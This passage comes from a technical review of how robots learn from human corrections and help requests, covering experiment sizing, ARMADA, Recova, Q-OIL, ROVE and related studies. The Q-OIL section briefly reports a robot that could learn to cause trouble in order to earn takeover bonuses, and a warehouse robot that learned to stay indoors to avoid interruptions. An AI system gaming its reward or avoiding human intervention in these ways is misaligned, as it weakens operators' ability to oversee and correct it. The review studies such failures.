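The formula treats all attempts as independent, but attempts with the same person are correlated, because some people give clearer corrections than others and the robot carries those corrections from one attempt to the next. With *m* attempts per person and a correlation *r* between them, the required number of attempts grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For ten attempts per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 373 attempts from 38 people. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption that a pilot study would have to check.

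Longer sessions are a poor substitute for more people. With 64 attempts per person, as in Wang and colleagues' study, the factor is 7.3, and each group would need about 1,431 attempts in order to recruit 15 fewer people.

Smaller effects are much more expensive to detect. The table includes the made-up rates of 13% and 16% from the chain of premises.

| Departures in the two groups | Attempts per group, all independent | Attempts per group, ten per person |
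|---|---:|---:|
| 20% and 10% | 196 | 373 |
| 20% and 13% | 437 | 831 |
| 20% and 16% | 1,443 | 2,741 |
| 13% and 10% | 1,770 | 3,362 |

The last row could describe the comparison between "scheduled correction" and "ask and keep", which isolates the effect of asking. If most of the benefit comes from being corrected at all, choosing when to be corrected has only a small effect, so this comparison needs the most attempts.

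Rating errors increase the number of attempts needed. At the Toyota Research Institute, a separate team rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real attempts and disagreed with 6.25% of the original answers to the raters' questions. If raters missed 6.25% of departures and wrongly recorded a departure in 6.25% of the attempts without one, true rates of 20% and 10% would appear as 23.75% and 15%. Detecting this smaller gap would take about 316 independent attempts per group instead of 196.

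If engineers pool everyone's corrections and train one policy per group, the experiment compares only a few policies, however many attempts the robots make, and a lucky training run could decide the result. Each person's robot should therefore keep only that person's corrections, or the engineers should train several policies per group. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) makes a similar point about a robot that does many jobs in a row without a reset. Each job depends on the state the last one left, so the whole run should count as one observation.

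Robotics experiments are usually far smaller than this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) surveyed 113 papers on methods for robot hands, of which 89 tested a real robot. Among the 39 that gave a number of trials for each task or condition, the most common number was 10 and the median was 15. With 15 independent attempts per group, the chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% is about 12%. The Toyota researchers ran 50 real attempts per task and policy, and with that many the chance would be about 29%. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy.

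If researchers keep adding trials to a small study until an ordinary test gives a significant result, the test's stated error rate is no longer valid, as Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* They developed a sequential test that lets researchers check the results after every pair of trials and stop early. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods, but it handles only success-or-failure outcomes.

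A newer test accepts any score between 0 and 1. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, start with the number 1 and multiply it after each pair of trials by

1 + *ξ*(*r*₁ − *r*₀),

where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the scores of the new and the old policy and *ξ* is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the number does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Researchers can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as it does. With *ξ* fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which the new policy scores 1 and the old one 0 would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. On existing robot data, the test saved up to 70% of the trials that a fixed-size test needed.

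This test would suit the four-group experiment if each person's score were the share of their ten attempts that contained no departure. Each person would then contribute only one score, so the test would not treat attempts with the same person as independent.

### The nearest existing experiments

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared later departures in robots that asked and kept the answers with those in robots that never asked. One of the few that come close is the outdoor exploration study by Jiang, Paris and colleagues, which compared sessions with and without alerts. However, the robot resumed exploring as before once it had followed a person's waypoint, which resembles "ask and forget", and the researchers did not count departures.

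Bajones and colleagues let their Lego-carrying robot work correctly at first so that people would come to expect it to. They assumed that the staged failures would then surprise people, but did not test what people predicted the robot would do. The study also had no group in which the robot failed without asking for help.

The closest precedent for the scheduled group is *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (2020). One learning agent could ask an expert to make the next move whenever it needed help, while the other took turns with the expert. The researchers varied how often each kind of help came and repeated every experiment 100 times. They counted the movements each trained agent needed to solve the task. This measures how efficiently the agent had learned, but not whether it did anything unexpected.

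## What robots do differently after being corrected

Engineers have two main ways to make a correction last beyond the current attempt. They can retrain the policy on what the person did or store the correction as text that the robot's software reads before later attempts.

### Training where the policy goes wrong

A policy that imitates demonstrations learns only from situations that skilled operators get into. If its gripper drifts 3 centimetres to the left of the usual path, the cameras show a view that no demonstration contains. The next movement is more likely to be wrong, and the gripper may drift further.

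Even a low error rate can add up. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in 1% of steps while it is on a familiar path and, in the worst case, never finds its way back after the first one. Over *T* steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ), summed over steps *t* = 1 to *T*.

If a policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never returns to the path afterward, it takes on average 37 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 114 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length roughly triples the number. A policy that returned to the path after every mistake would average only one wrong step in 100 and two in 200.

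DAgger, a method from 2011, teaches a policy to get back on course after a mistake. While the policy controls the robot, an expert supplies the right action for the states the robot reaches. Engineers add these examples to the original demonstrations and retrain the policy. They then repeat the process, because the new policy makes different mistakes. According to *Q-OIL*, when data is collected this way, errors grow in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

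Supplying an action for every state is awkward with a robot arm, since the person has to judge how they would move the arm while the policy is moving it. Later methods collect corrections for only part of a run. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by who decides when a correction starts. In HG-DAgger (2019) and Sirius (2023), the person decides, so they have to watch all the time. Sirius also gives the corrections extra weight in training. In ThriftyDAgger (2021), the robot requests help when a state is unfamiliar or failure seems likely, within a limit on the person's time.

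Deciding when a human steps in also determines which mistakes get into the training data. A robot that asks for help only when its failure detector raises an alarm will collect few corrections for mistakes the detector misses, so retraining may leave those mistakes in place.

### Corrections kept as text

A robot that runs on written programs can use a correction at once, whereas retraining a VLA takes hours of computing. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain et al., 2026) describes ARCHITECT, a system in which a language model writes the program that controls a robot arm. A vision-language model checks each subgoal, and if the check fails, the robot asks the person for a correction, such as "grasp the cup from the top". The software turns the answer into a short rule or a piece of code and adds it to a library, which the language model reads in full before it writes the next program.

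Six people tried this with two similar tasks, placing a cup upright on a table and placing a box upright on a shelf. When the library started empty, the robot asked for an average of 4.67 corrections per trial. When the library started with the person's own corrections from the earlier task, the robot asked for an average of 0.83, and three of the six people did not have to correct it.

This study comes unusually close to testing whether asking for help reduces later trouble, because the robot asked after a failed check, kept the answer and used it on a different task. But both versions of the robot asked for help, so the comparison measures the benefit of keeping answers rather than of asking. It also counts only the failures that the check detected, and the test was small, with six people and two tasks.

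A second experiment suggests that the content of the correction matters. An expert corrected the robot after each of up to five attempts at a task, and the researchers then ran the final program ten times. The program succeeded 81% of the time on average across eight tasks, compared with 38% when a vision-language model supplied the corrections. The robot did equally well at putting a banana on a plate with either source of corrections, but it learned to remove a cloth and pick up the banana underneath only from the expert's.

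*From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (2026) describes a similar system, MEMO, in which the person starts the exchange by stopping the robot and commenting on its mistake. A language model removes details that apply only to the current scene. For example, it might reduce a comment with the exact coordinates of a door handle to "move to the door handle". MEMO stores the simplified comment with the action and object involved, so that it can look it up when the robot next does something similar.

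A correction that turns out to be wrong is easier to undo if the robot stored it as a written rule, which a person can read and delete, than if the robot was retrained on it. After retraining, it is hard to find and remove the effect of one takeover from the neural network's weights.

### ARMADA

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest test of robots that ask for help, receive takeovers and learn from them over several rounds. Its system runs several robots at once, and each requests help when a failure detector called FLOAT raises an alarm. The requests join a queue, and the next free operator takes the oldest one.

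FLOAT compares the run so far with every demonstration of the task. It uses the numbers that the policy computes from the camera images, and pairs moments of the run with moments of a demonstration by optimal transport, the matching technique that Wormhole also uses. The score is

*λ* = minₙ Σ *μ*ᵢⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ,

where *c*ᵢⱼ measures how much moment *i* of demonstration *n* differs from moment *j* of the run, and *μ*ᵢⱼ is the weight of that pair in the matching. The minimum means that a run looks normal if it resembles any one demonstration. The alarm threshold comes from the scores of earlier successful runs.

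After an alarm, the robot can rewind to the latest point at which the score was no more than 20% of its current value, while a person restores the scene, for example by gathering spilled marbles. The operator then shows the robot how to continue from a situation it could plausibly encounter again.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on four real tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They report that FLOAT's balanced accuracy averaged nearly 95%, more than 20 percentage points above that of STAC, the detector that compares successive action chunks. In another comparison, on two of the tasks, FLOAT scored 94.5% on the marbles but only 80.2% on the mug. Even with perfect scores on the other two tasks, the average would be 93.7%, so the two comparisons must have used different runs. With the mug, FLOAT missed 22% of failures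 and raised an alarm in about 18% of successful runs. One false alarm came when the robot took unusually long to grasp the mug but then hung it up correctly.

Each policy started with 50 demonstrations. In each of three rounds, the researchers ran 30 episodes to set the alarm threshold and 30 more to test the robot and collect corrections. They retrained the policy after the first and second rounds.

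| Change from first to third round | ARMADA | Sirius |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success rate | +25.9 points | Less than a quarter of ARMADA's gain |
| Human intervention rate | −23.3 points | −8.8 points |

The "more than 4× increase in success rate" in the abstract refers to the size of the gain relative to Sirius, not to the robots succeeding four times as often as before.

ARMADA's intervention rate could also fall further because it was higher than Sirius's in the first round, as rewinding adds to the work people do. Sirius also differs from ARMADA in that a person watches and decides when to step in, the robot does not rewind, and the training gives corrections different weights. When Yu and colleagues removed rewinding from ARMADA, its policies improved noticeably less. A good part of ARMADA's advantage therefore comes from how people and robots restore the scene after an alarm, and we can't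 tell from the comparison how much comes from the robot asking for help.

Asking for help has a clearer benefit for the operators' time. The researchers had three robots fold towels in parallel, each with different clutter around it, and collected more than twice as many corrections as they did with one robot in the same time. The retrained policies also did better in a fourth scene that none of the robots had worked in, probably because there were more corrections and they were more varied.

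After retraining, the policy still made some errors in estimating how far a mug had turned or how deeply the gripper had grasped a cup. Yu and colleagues attribute these errors to perception and doubt that corrected movements alone can fix them.

### What a falling intervention rate leaves out

ARMADA's success rate rose as its intervention rate fell, so the drop in interventions was not just the result of the detector becoming less sensitive.

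Neither figure counts unexpected behaviour. If a robot hangs up the mug but knocks over a glass without triggering an alarm, the run counts as a success without an intervention. If the robot hesitates long enough to trigger an alarm, the intervention rate rises, even if a person wouldn't find its behaviour surprising. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to predict what the robots would do, so the results can't show whether people came to understand the robots better.

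A robot can also ask for help less often just because its rule for asking has changed. The exploring robot that Jiang and colleagues tested sent fewer alerts because it had learned when help was worth requesting, but it had not learned to explore without getting stuck.

### Calling a person after the robot's own recovery fails

In Recova, robots try to repair many of their failures before asking a person for help. Liu and colleagues train one policy to do the task and another to restore the scene when something goes wrong. An AI agent that writes code first practises in a simulated copy of the workstation. For four tasks, it developed 25 recovery skills, such as pushing down a ring that has caught on the tip of a peg.

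On the real robots, a vision-language model monitors the task policy. When it detects a problem, it selects a recovery, the recovery policy attempts it within a time limit, and the model checks whether the task can continue. The robot calls an operator if it has no trained recovery for the problem, if the recovery fails, or if the task policy has stalled without disturbing the scene, which leaves nothing to restore. The operator's demonstration goes into the training data of whichever policy needed it.

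| Success in 20 trials per task | Pencil box | Stacking rings | Drawing a tile | Discarding a tile | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before retraining | 20% | 35% | 25% | 15% | 23.8% |
| After retraining | 70% | 75% | 85% | 80% | 77.5% |
| With recovery skills as well | 85% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |

Retraining produced most of the gain. The new training data for the task policy consisted of people's demonstrations and the robots' own successful runs, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

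Liu and colleagues tracked the intervention rate, the share of episodes in which a person took over, on one task, drawing a mahjong tile. It fell from seven of eight episodes in the first round to none of seven in the fourth. Seven episodes are too few to show that the robot no longer needed people. If the true rate were 35%, seven episodes in a row without a takeover would still happen about 5% of the time. In a later session with four robots, the task policy completed 22 of 31 episodes and people were in control for 11% of the robots' combined time.

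Recovery skills can also lower the intervention rate without reducing the number of mistakes. When a robot places a ring on a peg, for example, the ring may catch as often as before, but the robot now pushes it down and nobody has to step in.

### When the correction is worse than the mistake

These methods work best if people's corrections are good, but the operators in *Q-OIL*'s simulated tests improved on the robot's action in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. They mostly stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than after a single bad movement. By that point the situation was often difficult, and 30.1% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal.

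The researchers also estimated how directly people's actions led to the goal. Actions in corrections implied a route 3.16 times as long as the best available one, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. These estimates depend on a reference policy that the researchers trained. If that policy grasps an object from the right, a person who grasps it from the left may score poorly even though their choice would have worked.

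*Q-OIL* therefore treats a correction as a hint about what to try. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error from rewards, and adds a small bonus *b* to each step in which a person was in control. The robot keeps two estimates of how valuable an action is, which it trains towards these targets:

Task estimate: *r* + *γ* *Q*_task(*s*′, *a*′)

Optimistic estimate: *r* + *b* + *γ* *Q*_task(*s*′, *a*′)

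Here *r* is the ordinary reward, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next situation and action, and *γ* discounts later rewards. The optimistic estimate guides the policy, but both targets use the task estimate, which contains no bonus, for the value of the next step.

With a single estimate, the bonus would also raise the estimated value of the actions that led to the takeover. Suppose the robot drops the bowl, a person takes over and the next step earns a bonus of 0.5. With *γ* = 0.99, the robot would overestimate the value of dropping the bowl by 0.495, and it could learn to get into trouble because the takeover brings a bonus. The warehouse robot did the opposite, learning to stay indoors to avoid interruptions. When the researchers increased the bonus in simulation, performance fell with a single estimate but stayed stable with two.

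They also used the method to improve a VLA on two real tasks for a two-armed robot. After training, the robot put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts and poured coffee beans into a beaker in 70%. The same training without the bonus reached 0% and 30%. On the backpack task, the supervisor took over 17 times during training with the bonus and 36 times without it. The coffee test had only ten attempts per method, so its percentages are rough.

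Good corrections are even harder to give to a humanoid robot. In *ROVE* (2026), an operator in a headset takes over the robot's whole body and both hands by moving their own. Operators first try to match the robot's pose, and even skilled ones often hesitate or pull a hand back before they make progress. A policy trained to imitate everything in the takeovers, as HG-DAgger does, did worse on both tested tasks than the policy without corrections, and it often moved hesitantly.

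*ROVE* used the same takeovers but trained a second network to estimate how close the robot was to finishing. The policy then learned to prefer movements that raised this estimate, and the training did not treat the operator's initial hesitation as part of the recovery. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. Takeovers can therefore help or harm a policy depending on how engineers train on them. Part of *ROVE*'s advantage may come from videos of people, which its second network used and HG-DAgger did not.

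A robot can try to get a better correction by asking for something specific. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) names the feature it is unsure about, such as a nearby laptop, before it requests a demonstration, so the person knows what to show.

### Improvements that add new faults

The company Physical Intelligence trains robots on corrections together with the robots' own successes and failures. In *π∗0.6* (2025), the number of tasks a robot completed per hour more than doubled for espresso making and for folding varied laundry, and the failure rate roughly halved. For box assembly, output per hour fell at first and then improved significantly. Because the training combined all of this data, the results don't show how much the corrections contributed.

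Retraining on a few corrections can also make the policy worse at what it already does well. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, cite earlier work in which a policy trained on little data kept targeting the objects or positions in that data, even when a new instruction named something else. If that happened to the kitchen robot, corrections for grasping the bowl could make it reach for the bowl when someone asks for the mug.

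Lu and colleagues leave the VLA unchanged and train a small network to choose the random noise from which the VLA generates each action chunk. The choice of noise steers the VLA towards useful movements it can already make. A person's correction can also guide this network, because related methods work out which noise would have produced the corrected movement.

The method still carries risk. The version that scored best in simulation was trained by trial and error and tended to choose noise unlike the noise the VLA had been trained on. On real robots, such noise was associated with unsafe motions and emergency stops. Lu and colleagues recommend a different version for real robots, which learns only from successful runs and needs much less computation.

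### When stepping in does not rescue the attempt

A correction may also come too late or be too difficult to carry out. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model supervise a vision-language-action model (VLA) in simulated kitchens. If the VLA stalls or goes for the wrong object, the supervisor rewords the instruction and, if that fails, briefly takes over the arm. The VLA doesn't change, so the experiment tests only whether intervening rescues the current attempt.

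In a review of 35 failed skill attempts, the robot recovered in 11 cases after the supervisor stepped in. It failed to finish 22, and two were unclear. A stronger supervisor did better in a separate set of runs, where 20 of 35 interventions after an error led to success. Physical execution was usually the hardest part. Some corrective grasps missed, and in other cases the vision-language-action (VLA) model couldn't find its target after regaining control. In one run, the supervisor told the robot to fetch a spatula it was already using to stir corn.

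The stronger supervisor raised the number of completed tasks from 115 to 141 out of 200. It rescued 37 of the VLA's 85 failures, but 11 tasks that the VLA had completed alone now failed. The overall success rate with a supervisor is

*S* = *br* + (1 − *b*)*s*,

where *b* is the success rate without it, *r* the share of those successes that survive and *s* the share of failures it rescues. For a VLA that already succeeds 95% of the time, a supervisor that rescues 43.5% of failures has to preserve about 98% of successes just to break even. The same arithmetic applies to retraining. The better a policy already is, the less room there is for a correction that breaks something else.

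Shen and colleagues also ran a control in which the software only repeated the original instruction at regular intervals, without judging what had gone wrong. With this repetition, the VLA solved 17 of the 85 tasks (20%) that it had failed alone. The 11 tasks lost under the supervisor also failed in this control, so the supervisor may not have caused those losses.

### Learning from failures without asking anyone

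A robot may be able to work out its own corrections. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Learning from Failure*, the software matches each moment of a failed run to a similar moment in a successful one. It uses the successful run to propose alternative movements, predicts the outcome of each and keeps the one that should bring the robot closest to finishing the task. The networks that make these predictions learned mostly from videos of people handling objects, and then from the robot's own runs.

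Across seven real tasks on two robots, this raised the average success rate from 40% to 81%. People did not correct the robots, but they reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded, so the robots still relied on people to recognise their failures.

On five of the tasks, the researchers kept the robot's runs the same and changed only the corrections they added. Each policy then had 15 attempts per task.

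| Corrections added to the same runs | Success |
|---|---:|
| None | 62.7% |
| The movement with the best predicted outcome | 85.3% |
| The movement with the median predicted outcome | 57.3% |
| A movement chosen at random | 52.0% |
| The movement with the worst predicted outcome | 48.0% |

The same number of robot runs could thus produce a better or worse policy, depending on the corrections. Poor corrections were worse than none, which agrees with the result for HG-DAgger on the humanoid.

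The software did best with small mistakes. It produced usable corrections for all 14 failures where the gripper had strayed only a little from a successful path, but for only 10 of the 15 where it had strayed further. It also produced corrections for 3 of the 8 failures that could no longer be fixed. If a robot can handle small mistakes by itself, a person's time is probably better spent on the larger ones.

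This experiment separates the value of corrections from that of extra robot runs, though its corrections came from software. *DreamVLA*'s comparison of corrected and ordinary runs similarly accounts for data volume. ARMADA, Recova and *π∗0.6* do not separate these effects, because their later policies learned from more data as well as from corrections. None of these studies compared robots that received equivalent corrections and differed only in whether they had asked for them.
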